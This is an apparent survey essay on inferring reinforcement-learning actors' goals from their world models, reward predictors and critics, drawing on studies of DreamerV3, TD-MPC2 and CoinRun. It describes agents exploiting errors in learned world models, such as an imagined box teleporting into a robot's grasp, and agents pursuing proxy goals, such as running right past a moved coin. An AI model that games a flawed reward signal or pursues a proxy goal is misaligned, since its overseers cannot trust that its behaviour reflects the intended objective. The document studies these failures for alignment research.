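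*When the World Model Lies* (Khassanov, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, appears to be the only direct comparison of imagined and recorded reward for DreamerV3. The agent controlled a simulated ant in a maze where rewards were rare. After 500,000 steps, the average imagined reward over five runs was 1.50, while the average reward in the replay buffer was 0.030. Some gap is normal in an improving agent, because the buffer includes experience from earlier, weaker actors. But this agent's return in evaluation stayed below 0.05, so it had not become good at the real task. In a version of the maze with frequent rewards, the gap between imagined and recorded reward stayed below 0.05.

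Those figures were measured, but the preprint's claim that three countermeasures together would shrink the gap about 14-fold is a model's prediction that Khassanov had not yet tested. The measurements come from a single author and need replication, but they suggest that new data may not be enough when rewards are rare. One possible reason is that the agent corrects a falsely predicted reward only by going where the reward is supposed to be, so an ant that can't reach that part of the maze never collects the evidence against the prediction.

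An agent trained on a fixed set of recordings can't collect that evidence. Dreamer 4's imagined pickaxes, made from materials that don't work in the real game, came from such a setup. Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) found similar errors with real robots in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*. They trained a policy for a humanoid robot to grasp and lift a box inside a large video model of the Dreamer 4 type. In one exploit, the hand moved into a lifting pose and the imagined box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid toward it. Someone who saw the real robot make these gestures without touching the box would have trouble guessing their purpose.

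Amigo and colleagues ran the exploiting policies on the real robot, added the recordings to the training data and repeated this for seven rounds. The final policy lifted the box in eight of ten attempts. They also trained policies in a smaller DreamerV3-type latent model learned from recordings. On the real robots, these policies failed all ten attempts at each of three tasks.

A world model can also become wrong after training because the environment has changed. In *Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) lowered the floor's friction for a released DreamerV3 agent that makes a two-legged body walk. The actor's real reward fell from about 650 to about 200. They also measured how far the motion in each rollout departed from simple extrapolation, and in imagined rollouts this measure didn't change with friction. It tracks only motion, so it doesn't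 show that predicted reward stayed high. The model had also seen only five frames of the slippery floor before imagining the rest, perhaps too few to reveal the friction. Still, an actor that slides on such a floor may be trying to walk just as it did before.

In the same study, Schäfer and colleagues trained an actor on 64-step rollouts. It reached a reward of about 400, compared with about 955 for the standard 15 steps. Model errors building up over the longer rollouts could explain the lower reward, but training was unstable, and the researchers don't claim that model errors were the cause.

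Imagined and real returns therefore seem most likely to agree when the actor keeps supplying new data, rollouts are short and rewards are frequent. The studies differ too much to rank these conditions. Long rollouts can still produce a capable policy. Kieto's policy won most of its games from one side after training on very long rollouts, with real games used to correct the model and select the policy. If a Dreamer actor was trained on fixed recordings or with rare rewards, an investigator should compare imagined and real returns before treating the actor's behavior as evidence of its goal.

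### The actor compared with a planner in the same model

Even with a perfect world model, the actor may not follow the best policy under that model. It has to produce an action for any latent state in one pass through a fairly small network. Training may have stopped early or settled on a mediocre strategy, or the actor may have lost an old skill while the world model stayed intact.

An investigator can use a planner to measure how far the actor falls short of its imagined objective. The investigator freezes the trained agent and chooses its actions by lookahead, as PlaNet does, but adds the critic's value estimate for the last state to the predicted rewards of each candidate action sequence. The planner uses the same latent states, predictions and value estimates that were used to train the actor. If the planner gets a higher return than the actor inside the model, the actor missed better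 actions that could have been found with its own model.

Koul, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Dream and Search to Control*, added lookahead to DreamerV1 on 20 simulated control tasks. Their simpler method sampled 100 actions from the actor's proposals and 50 at random, followed each with a ten-step rollout, and chose the action with the highest estimated return. A second method built a search tree. Both improved average performance for a given amount of experience, and on most tasks the simpler method did as well as the tree. The paper shows these gains as learning curves and doesn't give numbers in the text. On the hopper tasks, search was at first slightly worse than plain Dreamer. Koul and colleagues suspect that early errors in the reward and value estimates accumulated during the search.

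Spieler and Behnke's planner starts from five variations on what the actor would do and improves each with one gradient step through the world model. Adding it to Dreamer raised the average score from 751 to 836 on Cheetah Run, from 182 to 298 on Hopper Hop and from 575 to 632 on Walker Run. On Acrobot Swingup it rose from 134 to 147, which is small compared with the standard deviation of about 100.

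In both studies the planner also chose actions during training, so the gains reflect better data as well as better choices. They don't measure how far a trained Dreamer actor falls short of the best it could do under its model. *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (2026) cites the progression from Dreamer to TD-MPC, an agent that plans as it acts, as evidence that lookahead can improve performance. But the two agents also have different world models, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of lookahead either.

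Spieler and Behnke provide a cleaner test by running two other trained agents with their planners and then with their policy networks alone, using the same weights. TD-MPC2, the successor to TD-MPC, has a policy network that proposes actions to the planner. BMPC has a similar design but trains its policy to imitate the planner. The table gives averages over eight tasks per benchmark; Meta-World scores are success rates.

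| Agent | Benchmark | Policy alone | With planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | DeepMind Control | 367 | 657 |
| TD-MPC2 | HumanoidBench | 224 | 761 |
| TD-MPC2 | Meta-World | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| BMPC | DeepMind Control | 706 | 711 |
| BMPC | HumanoidBench | 428 | 769 |
| BMPC | Meta-World | 0.83 | 0.58 |

On one task, making a simulated humanoid walk, TD-MPC2's policy scored 142 alone and 899 with the planner, out of a maximum of 1,000. An observer who saw only the policy might doubt that the agent had trained to walk, yet its world model and value estimates were good enough for it to walk well with the planner. A Dreamer actor probably falls short by less, because it must act without a planner from the start. DreamerV1's actor beat the planner-based PlaNet on most tasks.

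A planner can also fail to reveal an actor's shortfall. In Spieler and Behnke's comparison, a planner that looked a single step ahead did worse than the plain Dreamer actor on three of the four tasks, but this doesn't establish whether the actor could have done better. Inaccurate value estimates can hide a shortfall too. Spieler and Behnke took a TD-MPC2 agent that had learned to run a simulated dog without planning, and used its value networks to score runs by a much stronger policy. The networks gave all the runs about the same value, far below what the runs earned. A planner relying on those networks would have had little basis for choosing the stronger behavior.

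### Two corridor actors with the same score

The two gaps can produce the same score in the real environment. One actor starts in cell 1 and heads left because its world model contains the false shortcut. Another starts in cell 3 and always steps right, although its world model correctly predicts the coin's new position in cell 2.

| Actor | Actor's return in the model | Planner's return in the model | Actor's return in the real corridor |
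|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the false shortcut | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always steps right | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both actors collect nothing in the real corridor. The first does as well as the planner in the model, and the gap between its imagined and real returns points to a model error, though a mistake in how the investigator scores the rollouts would produce the same gap. The second earns 0 in both the model and the real corridor while the planner earns 1, so the agent's model contains the information it needed to reach the coin. Someone who inferred this actor's goal from the reward predictor would wrongly expect it to step left.

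We can't tell from the planner why the second actor misses the coin. It may have learned "go right" as a proxy goal, or its network may produce the same action whatever the input. For the humanoid policy that scored 142, inability to walk is a more natural explanation than a preference for standing still. Choosing between such explanations requires evidence about what else the actor can do.

The planner's result depends on how far it looks ahead. Suppose the coin is in cell 1, the agent starts in cell 3, and the critic still outputs the values it learned when the coin was in cell 5. A planner that looks one step ahead scores a step left at 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 and a step right at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. It therefore moves right, away from the coin, as the actor does, even though the world model predicts the coin correctly. If it looked two steps ahead, it would find that moving left twice earns 0.9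 in predicted reward.

A planner can also exploit model errors. In the false-shortcut corridor, the planner walks into the wall just as the actor does, so its choices also need testing in the real environment. On Meta-World, BMPC's policy succeeded more often alone than with its planner, although with three training runs per task the difference could be partly chance. On a button-pressing task, the policy succeeded in every run alone but in only a third of runs with the planner. An investigator who used the planner's choices as the standard for the agent's goal would have judged the policy that pressed the button to have the wrong goal.

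## What the world model's reward predictor and latent state say about the actor

To find out what training pushed an actor toward, an investigator can read the reward predictor directly, without building a planner. In DreamerV3, the predictor is a small network that takes in a latent state and assigns a probability to each of many possible rewards. The predicted reward is the average of those rewards, weighted by probability. The investigator loads a checkpoint (a copy of the agent's weights saved during training), runs recorded episodes through the encoder and recurrent network, and notes where the predicted reward is high.

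In simple cases, training at that checkpoint was pushing the actor toward the states with the highest predicted reward. But the investigator also has to read the continue predictor. Suppose the corridor's reward predictor is 0.2 too high at every step. Entering the coin's cell still has the highest predicted reward, 1.2, but it ends the episode. An actor that avoids the coin forever collects 0.2 at every step, which is worth 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2, so training would push the actor away from the coin. In long tasks the critic's estimates matter too, since they make up most of the return.

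Even a correct interpretation of the reward predictor describes only the training signal at one moment, which is not enough to identify the actor's goal. The predictor may have learned a proxy for the reward from the same data as the actor. It keeps changing during training, and the actor is still shaped by earlier versions. The actor also never uses the predictor to choose an action.

### Two reward predictors and a moved coin

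A reward predictor that responds to the coin and one that responds to the right-hand end fit the corridor's training data equally well. The investigator can tell them apart by moving the coin to cell 2.

| Predictor responds to | Predicted reward for entering cell 2 | Predicted reward for entering cell 5 | Best first step from cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin | 1 | 0 | Left |
| The right-hand end | 0 | 1 | Right |

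A predictor could also give partial credit to both features and output something like 0.5 in each cell.

This test shows what the predictor learned, but it is weak evidence about the actor. The actor's training never used the predictions in the table, so a Reinforce actor would have turned out the same under either predictor.

The test gives some evidence about the actor, since the predictor and the actor read the same latent state and may both rely on a feature that is prominent there. But the predictor has to distinguish cell 5 from the other four cells, while an actor can be optimal in the training corridor by outputting "right" whatever it receives.

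Some data can correct the predictor without correcting the actor. Suppose the designer adds episodes that have the coin in cell 2 and always start in cell 1. The agent steps right, collects 1, and the episode ends. The reward predictor learns to respond to the coin, because these episodes are evidence that the right-hand end isn't the source of reward. The actor learns nothing new, because stepping right is still the best action. The agent is never to the right of the coin in these episodes, so no rollout starts there. Training could end with a predictor that responds to the coin and an actor that always steps right. Someone who trusted the predictor would wrongly expect this agent to turn back for a coin behind it.

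The same ambiguity applies to the continue predictor, which may learn a different rule from the reward predictor. If the reward predictor has learned "coin" and the continue predictor has learned "cell 5", reaching a coin in cell 2 gives a reward of 1 without ending the imagined episode. If the model also leaves the coin in place, an agent can step off it and back on, collecting 1 every second step. Starting from cell 3, the discounted return is 1 / (1 − 0.81), or about 5.3. The current actor has never trained on this, but if rollouts began to include the moved coin, training would push it to move back and forth between two cells. The two predictors together are therefore better evidence of what further training would do to an actor than of what the actor is doing now.

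### Earlier predictors leave their mark

The reward predictor can change quickly because it learns from labeled examples. An actor trained with Reinforce mostly has to sample a better action before training can make that action more likely. Suppose 1 percent of a DreamerV3 agent's recorded steps now have the agent in cell 3 and the coin in cell 2, and the predictor already responds to the coin. Each update starts 1,024 rollouts, about ten of them in this situation. If earlier training has made the actor almost always step right, the randomness built into its output makes it step left only about once in 200 attempts, so it tries the correct first step about once in 20 updates. Until it has made enough of these attempts for training to change its behavior, the actor still reflects an earlier version of the reward predictor.

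The reward predictor and critic can mislead the actor from the start of training. Hafner and colleagues noticed that, when randomly initialized, both can output large rewards before they have learned anything, and that this can delay learning. They now set the output weights of both networks to zero, so that both start by predicting 0 everywhere.

An investigator with a series of checkpoints can reconstruct which states had high predicted reward at each stage of training, but can't tell from them how much of what the actor learned at each stage remains in its weights.

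### An actor that lost a skill while the reward predictor kept its knowledge

The actor doesn't use the reward predictor to choose actions, so the predictor can stay accurate while the behavior it once trained deteriorates. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Nijjer (2026) measured a case of this in DreamerV3.

The study concerns agents that learn several tasks one after another and tend to forget the earlier ones. In *The Effectiveness of World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Kessler, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2022) gave DreamerV2 a replay buffer that keeps experience from earlier tasks, so the world model keeps training on those tasks. They expected the policy to stay competent on them because it trains inside the world model. Nijjer tested that expectation by measuring each part of the agent separately.

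The agent had a world model with 17 million parameters and an actor with 1.8 million. It learned four tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid-world puzzles, in a fixed order:

- DoorKey, where it fetches a key and unlocks a door
- SimpleCrossing, where it finds the gap in a wall
- LavaGap, where it finds the gap in a strip of lava
- MultiRoom, where it goes through a door into a second room

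During each phase the agent acted in only one task, but the replay buffer kept everything from the earlier phases. The agent moved to the next phase once its average return was at least 0.6 on every task so far in three consecutive evaluations, or after 150,000 steps. A return near 1 means the agent reaches the goal quickly, and 0 means it fails. Nijjer ran the sequence with three random seeds.

In all three runs, the actor's return at the end of training was lowest on SimpleCrossing, at 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25. It was about 0.96 on DoorKey, 0.94 on LavaGap and 0.8 on MultiRoom.

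Nijjer tested whether the reward predictor had forgotten SimpleCrossing too by measuring its reward discrimination, which is the average predicted reward at steps where the agent succeeded minus the average at steps with no reward. A predictor that can no longer distinguish the two scores about 0. Nijjer divided the score at the end of the whole sequence by the score at the end of the SimpleCrossing phase. The ratios for the three seeds were 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01, so the predictor had lost essentially none of its discrimination. Nijjer had registered the opposite prediction before running the test.

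Those episodes might have been easy for the predictor, so Nijjer also tested it on episodes from the deteriorated actor, including complete failures. Discrimination was 0.87 on these episodes, compared with 0.90 on the original selection, and the predictor gave no false reward in the failed episodes. The continue predictor still identified the ends of episodes almost perfectly.

The critic's average value on states from old tasks rose from 0.84 to 0.91 over the phases. A critic should estimate the reward the current actor will collect, so values this high are hard to reconcile with real returns of 0.25 to 0.51 on SimpleCrossing. The actor may have done better from those recorded states than from the start of an episode. Otherwise, the critic greatly overestimated returns on that task.

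The actor probably still headed for green squares but had lost the skill of getting past the wall in SimpleCrossing. MiniGrid gives the reward for reaching a green square in all four tasks, and the same actor still reached it reliably in the other three. Nijjer reports returns, not the paths the actor took, so the data can't settle whether the actor lost this skill or changed its goal. The shared square may also have helped the reward predictor, because the later tasks kept training it on the same sign of success.

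The latent state did change. Nijjer encoded old observations with the current world model and measured the margin by which the actions learned for a task still outscored the alternatives. This margin had fallen to −0.25 for the forgotten task, compared with 4.5 and 2.7 for two tasks that the agent retained. The reward predictor kept up with the changing latent state because it trained continually on recorded rewards. The actor also trained on the changing latent state, but only through imagined returns.

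Freezing the actor didn't preserve its skill. In a test without replay, Nijjer froze an actor that had mastered one task and let the world model keep learning. The actor's return on that task fell to 0, 0 and 0.07, because the world model's further training had changed the meaning of the latent states the actor takes as input.

These results depend on replay. When Nijjer trained an agent on two tasks without replay, its return on the first fell from 0.96 to 0, 0.27 and 0.12, and it also lost its latent representations for that task. Such an agent's reward predictor would be poor evidence even about what the actor had once trained on.

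### Relearning the skill from a frozen world model

If the world model still contained what the actor needed for SimpleCrossing, the actor should be able to relearn the skill without further interaction with the environment. Nijjer froze the final world model of each run and retrained only the actor on imagined rollouts that started from recorded SimpleCrossing episodes. The actor received up to 20,000 updates by one of two methods.

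One method, DreamerV3's usual reinforcement learning in imagination, failed with all three seeds. One actor reached a real return of 0.84 and then fell back to 0.38. Another never got above 0.57. The third collapsed to 0 and also lost most of its skill at another task, where its return dropped to 0.08.

The other method was imitation. The current actor generated rollouts, the frozen reward predictor and critic scored them, and the actor then trained to repeat the actions in the highest-scoring quarter. The results depended heavily on the scoring rule. Imitation restored the skill with all three seeds. Returns rose from 0.38 to 0.85 after 2,000 updates, from 0.66 to 0.92 after 3,500, and from 0.66 to 0.85 after 7,500, and performance on the other tasks didn't drop.

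Two of these actors started at 0.66, which is above the study's pass mark of 0.6 and higher than any of the final SimpleCrossing returns given above, so the word "forgotten" overstates how much they had to recover. Repeated evaluations of the same agent can differ considerably, as Nijjer notes elsewhere in the study, but the difference between the methods is large. Imitation took every actor past the recovery mark of 0.75, while reinforcement learning kept none of them above it.

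It is unknown why reinforcement learning failed. Nijjer suggests that an overoptimistic critic may have misled the actor, that noisy updates may have disturbed other skills, or that the actor may have lost some of its capacity to learn, but does not test these explanations. The published scores are returns in the real environment, so they do not show whether the failing actors did well inside the world model. If they did, that would point to model exploitation rather than a failure to learn.

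In each run, the original actor, the one retrained by reinforcement learning and the one retrained by imitation all shared the same frozen reward predictor. Their returns on SimpleCrossing ranged from 0 to 0.92 across the runs. Someone trying to recover an actor's goal from the reward predictor would have reached the same answer for all three actors in a run.

Nijjer also showed that the decline can be avoided. When the agent imitated its best rollouts of earlier tasks throughout training, it could still do all four tasks in all three runs, and all eight tasks of a longer sequence in three more runs. Imitating successful episodes from the replay buffer also preserved all four tasks, with somewhat lower returns on SimpleCrossing. That version selected episodes by the reward the agent actually received, so the reward predictor played no part in preserving the old skills.

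One researcher, Nijjer, ran these experiments on a small agent in grid worlds, with three seeds per experiment and one task order for each sequence length. Nijjer registered the protocols in advance, published the data and does not claim that the results extend to larger environments. Three seeds are too few to estimate how often an actor stops acting on rewards that its reward predictor still predicts accurately, but they are enough to show that this can happen.

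### What shapes the latent state

The reward predictor is a small network that takes the latent state as input. The latent state holds far more information than the reward, so it might seem a good place to look for the actor's goals. For example, if the latent state encodes the position of a coin, the actor's goal may involve the coin.

The weakness in this argument is that the world model's losses shape the latent state, while the actor's loss does not. At every step, the world model has to reconstruct 12,288 numbers for a 64 by 64 color image but predict only one reward. Encoding any visible detail that helps reconstruct the image can therefore reduce the world model's loss, even if that detail is irrelevant to the task.

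Hafner and colleagues tested two altered versions of DreamerV3 on 14 tasks, one in which reward and value predictions could not shape the latent state and one in which reconstruction could not. The learning curves show that performance depends mainly on reconstruction, though the reward and value signals improved it further on some tasks.

*Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) reports figures for Crafter, a lightweight game similar to Minecraft whose score gives extra weight to rare achievements. The paper's agent, also called Dreamer-CDP, is a version of DreamerV3 that predicts a learned summary of the next observation instead of reconstructing images.

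| Agent | Crafter score |
|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 14.5% |
| DreamerV3 without the reconstruction loss | 3.2% |
| Dreamer-CDP | 16.2% |
| Dreamer-CDP, reward predictor no longer shapes the latent state | 12.7% |

The standard deviations are between 1.2 and 2.1 points. In the last row, the reward predictor still learns and labels rollouts, but it doesn't shape the latent state. This causes a drop of 3.5 points, while removing reconstruction from DreamerV3 causes a drop of more than 11. The comparison is rough because the two drops come from different agents, but it agrees with the learning curves of Hafner and colleagues. Reward has some influence on what the latent state contains, but most of the content would be there without it.

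This separation is complete in the main setup of *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026), where a Dreamer agent explores out of a built-in drive for new experience and the task's reward affects neither the exploration nor the world model. A separate reward predictor, actor and critic then learn the task on top of the finished latent state. If that latent state encodes the coin, it would encode it just as well had the task been to avoid coins.

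### Encoded information and used information

Suppose the corridor's world model has also trained on recordings in which the coin moves around. To reconstruct the corridor, it must encode the agent's cell and the coin's cell in separate parts of its latent state. A probe, a simple model trained to predict some quantity from a network's internal state, might then recover the coin's position perfectly, even if the actor always steps right and ignores both parts. The probe's success therefore shows that the world model encodes the coin's position, not that the actor uses it.

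Failing to find the coin in the latent states would be more informative than finding it, since an actor can't follow a coin that its latent states leave out. But a probe can miss information that is present in a form it can't decode, so the investigator should check by comparing the latent states of corridors that differ only in the coin's position.

Most probing of world models has the same limitation as the successful coin probe. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, examined two models trained on Atari games: IRIS, which predicts game frames as sequences of discrete tokens, and DIAMOND, which generates them by gradually removing noise. In the game Breakout, linear probes explained 85 and 81 percent of the variation in the ball's horizontal position, and nearly all of the variation in the paddle's position and the score. (The last two are less impressive than they look,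 since probes on the raw pixels did almost as well.)

Zhang also shifted the hidden states of IRIS along the directions that the probes had found, and larger shifts changed the model's predictions more. Shifts in almost any direction might have the same effect. At most, the experiment shows that the world model uses the ball's position to predict the next frame. Zhang didn't measure whether any policy's actions changed.

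To test whether a Dreamer actor uses the coin's position, an investigator would change only that part of the latent state and check whether the action probabilities change. If they do, the actor responds to the coin's position, but that doesn't necessarily mean the coin is its goal. For example, an actor that crosses LavaGap safely has to use the lava's position to avoid it.

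## What the critic's value estimates say about the actor

The critic reads the same latent state as the actor and turns it into one number. An investigator could run a trained agent through thousands of states, rank them by that number and treat the highest-ranked states as the actor's goal. *Human preferences as RL critic values*, an online post, argues for something similar, suggesting that a critic may offer a much simpler interface than the rest of a system for reading, and even editing, the system's values and therefore its goals.

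A reader commenting on *Human preferences as RL critic values* gives the example of heroin. The drug would strongly excite a person's reward system, but that doesn't mean the person prefers heroin or plans to get it. Similarly, a critic shapes what the actor learns, but the actor may never have learned to pursue something the critic would score highly. This objection applies to inferring a Dreamer actor's goals from its critic, because the critic plays no part in choosing actions.

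### What the number measures

Because the critic predicts the rewards of the current actor, its values depend on what that actor does. Suppose the coin is in cell 2 of the corridor and the actor always steps right. From cell 1 the agent reaches the coin on its next step, so an accurate critic gives cell 1 a value of 1. Cell 3 is just as close to the coin, but its value is 0 because the actor walks away from the coin and collects nothing. Cells 4 and 5 have a value of 0 for the same reason. The most valuable cell is therefore at the left end of the corridor, and someone who read the values as the actor's desires would wrongly infer that it tries to go left.

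High values can also reflect nearness to a reward. In the training corridor, cell 4 has a value of 1 and cell 1 has a value of 0.729, although the same coin lies ahead of both.

An accurate critic's values also depend on the agent's competence. *Understanding RL Vision*, an interactive article, examines an agent that learned CoinRun with PPO. The coin is the game's only reward, so the critic's output is essentially the probability of finishing the level, with a small discount for time. The researchers edited the network's weights to make the agent blind to buzzsaws, one of the game's hazards. Over 10,000 levels, the share it lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent. The coin's reward had not changed, but an accurate critic for the edited agent would have to give lower values to levels with many buzzsaws.

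A high value estimate can also be wrong. In one level, the unedited agent's value rose from 95 to 98 percent for one time step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown background shape for a coin. Larger errors are possible in Dreamer because the critic learns mostly from predicted rewards, which can be far too high, as in the ant maze that Khassanov studied.

To check for such errors, the investigator can run the actor from a state and compare the discounted reward it collects with the critic's estimate. A match shows that the critic predicts this actor's reward well but doesn't identify the actor's goal. In the training corridor, an accurate critic gives the same values whether the actor seeks the coin or always goes right.

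### Comparing the critic's ranking with the actor's choices

Ranking actions is more informative than ranking states, because the investigator can set the result beside the actor's own probabilities. For each action a available in latent state s, the world model predicts a next latent state s′, and the action's score is

$$q(s,a) = \hat r(s') + \gamma\, \hat c(s')\, v(s')$$

Here r̂, ĉ and v are the outputs of the reward predictor, the continue predictor and the critic. The next state is partly random, so the investigator averages the score over several samples of it. When actions are continuous, as with a robot's joints, the investigator scores a selection of them.

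We have reason to expect the actor and critic to agree in familiar states. *Reinforcement Learning by Value Gradients* (2008) considers an idealized actor that trains to convergence while the critic stays fixed, and concludes that this actor always takes the action with the highest score. *Efficient Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the textbook result that, if the values are exact, switching to the highest-scoring action in every state never makes a policy worse, and improves it unless it was already optimal. So where the predictions and values are accurate, training should have corrected any action on which the actor and critic disagree. But a real Dreamer actor trains against a critic that keeps changing, and on lambda-returns that span more than one step, so small disagreements are unsurprising.

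Suppose the coin in the corridor has moved to cell 2, the agent is in cell 3, and the critic still outputs its training values of 0.81 for cell 2 and 1 for cell 4. The ranking of the two cells then depends on what the reward and continue predictors have learned.

| Used in the score | Step left to cell 2 | Step right to cell 4 | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic alone | 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | Right |
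| Critic, plus predictors that recognize the coin | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | Left |
| Critic, plus predictors that output 0.5 for cell 2 | 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.81 ≈ 0.86 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | Right |

In the middle row, entering cell 2 earns a predicted reward of 1 and ends the episode, which removes the critic's value for that cell, and the margin is narrow. In the bottom row, the reward predictor predicts half the reward for the coin and the continue predictor gives the episode a 50% chance of continuing, which is enough to put moving right ahead again.

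The actor may step right with a probability of 0.995 whichever row applies. If the predictors recognize the coin, the agent's model and critic favor an action that its actor almost never takes. Conversely, if the actor had learned to follow the coin, it would step left, and someone who looked only at the critic would have predicted the wrong move.

An error in the critic can also cause a disagreement. The score of 0.9 for stepping right is out of date, because an actor that always goes right no longer collects anything from cell 4. Spieler and Behnke's one-step planner relied on scores of this kind and mostly did worse than the plain Dreamer actor, so a disagreement is not necessarily evidence against the actor.

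The world model's predictions are another possible cause, particularly in a changed environment. *JEPA-TTT* (2026), a study of agents that plan with a learned model, shows cases in which the environment's dynamics changed and the unadapted model predicted a higher return for the plan that did worse in reality. Adapting the model restored the correct order. *AnyGoal* (2026), a benchmark, shows that a diverse set of world models had difficulty predicting events when behavior aimed at a new goal combined familiar states and actions in new ways. In a simulator, the investigator can avoid the problem by resetting to the same state before each action, taking the action in the environment itself and encoding the observation that follows. This leaves only the reward predictor, the continue predictor and the critic to check.

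Agreement between the scores and the actor's choices helps identify the actor's goal only where the candidate goals would lead to different actions, as in cell 3 after the coin has moved.

### The CoinRun agent that walked past its critic's favorite spot

Langosco and colleagues compared an actor with its critic in CoinRun after moving the coin. Their agent learned through PPO and had no world model. It starts each level on the left and has to avoid enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, which ends the episode. They trained it for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end next to a wall. Because the layouts varied, the agent had to learn to play the game instead of memorizing a route.

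In the test levels, Langosco and colleagues put the coin at random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It picked up some coins by running into them, so they worked out how often a policy that couldn't see the coin would collect it by accident. The trained agent missed the coin somewhat less often than such a policy would, so the coin may have slightly influenced its route.

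When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent became much less likely to miss the coin and run to the end. More random placement helped further. A reader of an earlier write-up, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), estimated from its graph that 2 percent cut these failures to about a third. Shah and colleagues replicated the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20 percent of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

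The 2 percent figure is not a general threshold. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained PPO agents in three grid worlds, varying the share of levels that distinguished the true goal from a proxy. In two of them, the agents kept pursuing the proxy until that share reached about 10 percent, while in the third, about 1 percent was enough to stop them. Someone examining a trained actor therefore needs to know how often its training data distinguished between the likely goals, and should be careful about dismissing a small share.

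Langosco and colleagues then collected 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin, and recorded the critic's value for each. Values were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. This critic could have predicted returns well throughout training, because the coin was always one step away when the agent reached the end.

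Up to this point the actor and the critic seem to match, since both could have learned to get to the end of the level. But that could mean moving right or reaching the wall, and in ordinary levels the two look the same because the wall stops the agent. Langosco and colleagues separated them by making the end wall permeable. In the typical episode they plot, the critic's value peaks at around time step 35, when the agent is just to the left of the wall. If the actor had followed the critic's values, it would have stopped at the wall or returned after passing through. Instead, it reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right through it every time.

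They conclude that the actor learned to move right while the critic learned to value the wall, and describe the actor's goal as "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". They attribute the difference to inductive biases, a network's tendencies to settle on one solution when several fit its training data. They also note that an actor could go wrong in this way even if its critic had learned the true values.

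The corridor suggests a simple reason for the split. An actor can output "right" in every cell, but a critic has to distinguish the cells to predict their different returns. If the right-hand wall were removed and cells 6 and 7 added, such an actor would continue past cell 4, where the value peaks. Neither network would have been trained on cells 6 and 7, so each would be extrapolating separately.

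This also limits what we can conclude from the permeable wall. In training, pressing right beside the wall collected the coin, and an actor could keep pressing right out of habit without aiming at anything further on. The critic's peak was a false prediction, since the coin was usually somewhere else in the test levels, so the actor wasn't rejecting an accurate estimate of what was good for it. The experiment does show that an investigator who treated the critic's highest value as the actor's goal would have predicted wrongly all 114 times.

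### Attribution maps of the value function

The 950 images show that the end of the level raised the critic's output, but not which part of the picture was responsible. An attribution map, or saliency map, is meant to identify that part. Langosco and colleagues used a version that shades each pixel according to how much the value would change if that pixel changed slightly.

Their maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. They relied only on the size of the effect because its direction was hard to interpret, as buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the value. From the maps alone, the wall seemed more important to the critic than the coin, though the coin might still matter somewhat.

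Value maps from training levels can suggest the wrong goal. In the ordinary game, the interface built for *Understanding RL Vision* shows the coin contributing positively to the value estimate, which might suggest that the agent's goal is to get the coin. When jbkjr and Langosco ran the same published agent in levels with a displaced coin, it ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In their value maps of such levels, the coin mostly lost its positive contribution.

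Jacob Hilton commented on their post that that loss could have several causes. The network's early layers might respond less to a coin in an unusual place, or its later layers might give the same response less weight. Because jbkjr and Langosco had used the altered levels to choose which features to display, they could also have left out a coin feature with a weak effect. When they followed the value through one whole episode, it may have reacted to the coin, but it rose far more as the agent approached the right-hand wall.

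Maps based on small changes can also miss features that affect the critic's output. If a critic outputs 1 whenever it detects a coin and 0 otherwise, slightly darkening one of the coin's pixels changes nothing, so the map is blank, even though removing the coin would lower the value to 0. Comparing whole images with and without a coin avoids this problem, so the 950 images are better evidence about the critic than the maps.

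Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, recommend tests of this kind. They reviewed how researchers used saliency maps to explain reinforcement learning agents and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to falsify. They then tested such explanations by altering situations in Atari games and concluded that the maps are better for suggesting hypotheses than for explaining behavior. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found only two studies that had moved toward systematic, quantitative analysis of saliency maps.

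Saliency maps have sometimes suggested useful hypotheses. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a review, describes two problems that these maps exposed. One agent performed well while relying on a hint that researchers had added to the screen, and a Ms. Pac-Man agent ran into ghosts because it wasn't attending to them. But the review notes that a saliency map explains a decision only in terms of the current state, and omits other possible causes such as the agent's plan or goal.

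Editing the network is a stronger check. The buzzsaw edit in *Understanding RL Vision* targeted a feature found with the maps and barely changed the agent's other abilities. This confirmed that the feature affected the agent's behavior as well as its value estimates. The agent lost 12.76 percent of levels to buzzsaws after the edit, but the original agent lost 32.2 percent when the buzzsaws were fully invisible. The network must therefore have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the maps did not show.

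In a Dreamer agent, a map of the current image could entirely miss the cause of a high value. The CoinRun agents had no memory, but Dreamer's critic also reads the recurrent state h. If a corridor went dark and the current image was black, the critic's value could still depend on a coin the agent saw earlier. The investigator would have to trace the value back through the recurrent network to the earlier images.

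### Whether the CoinRun result carries over to Dreamer

No one appears to have published a test that moves the goal and compares the actor with the critic in a Dreamer agent. The case for expecting the same split depends on how similar the two designs are.

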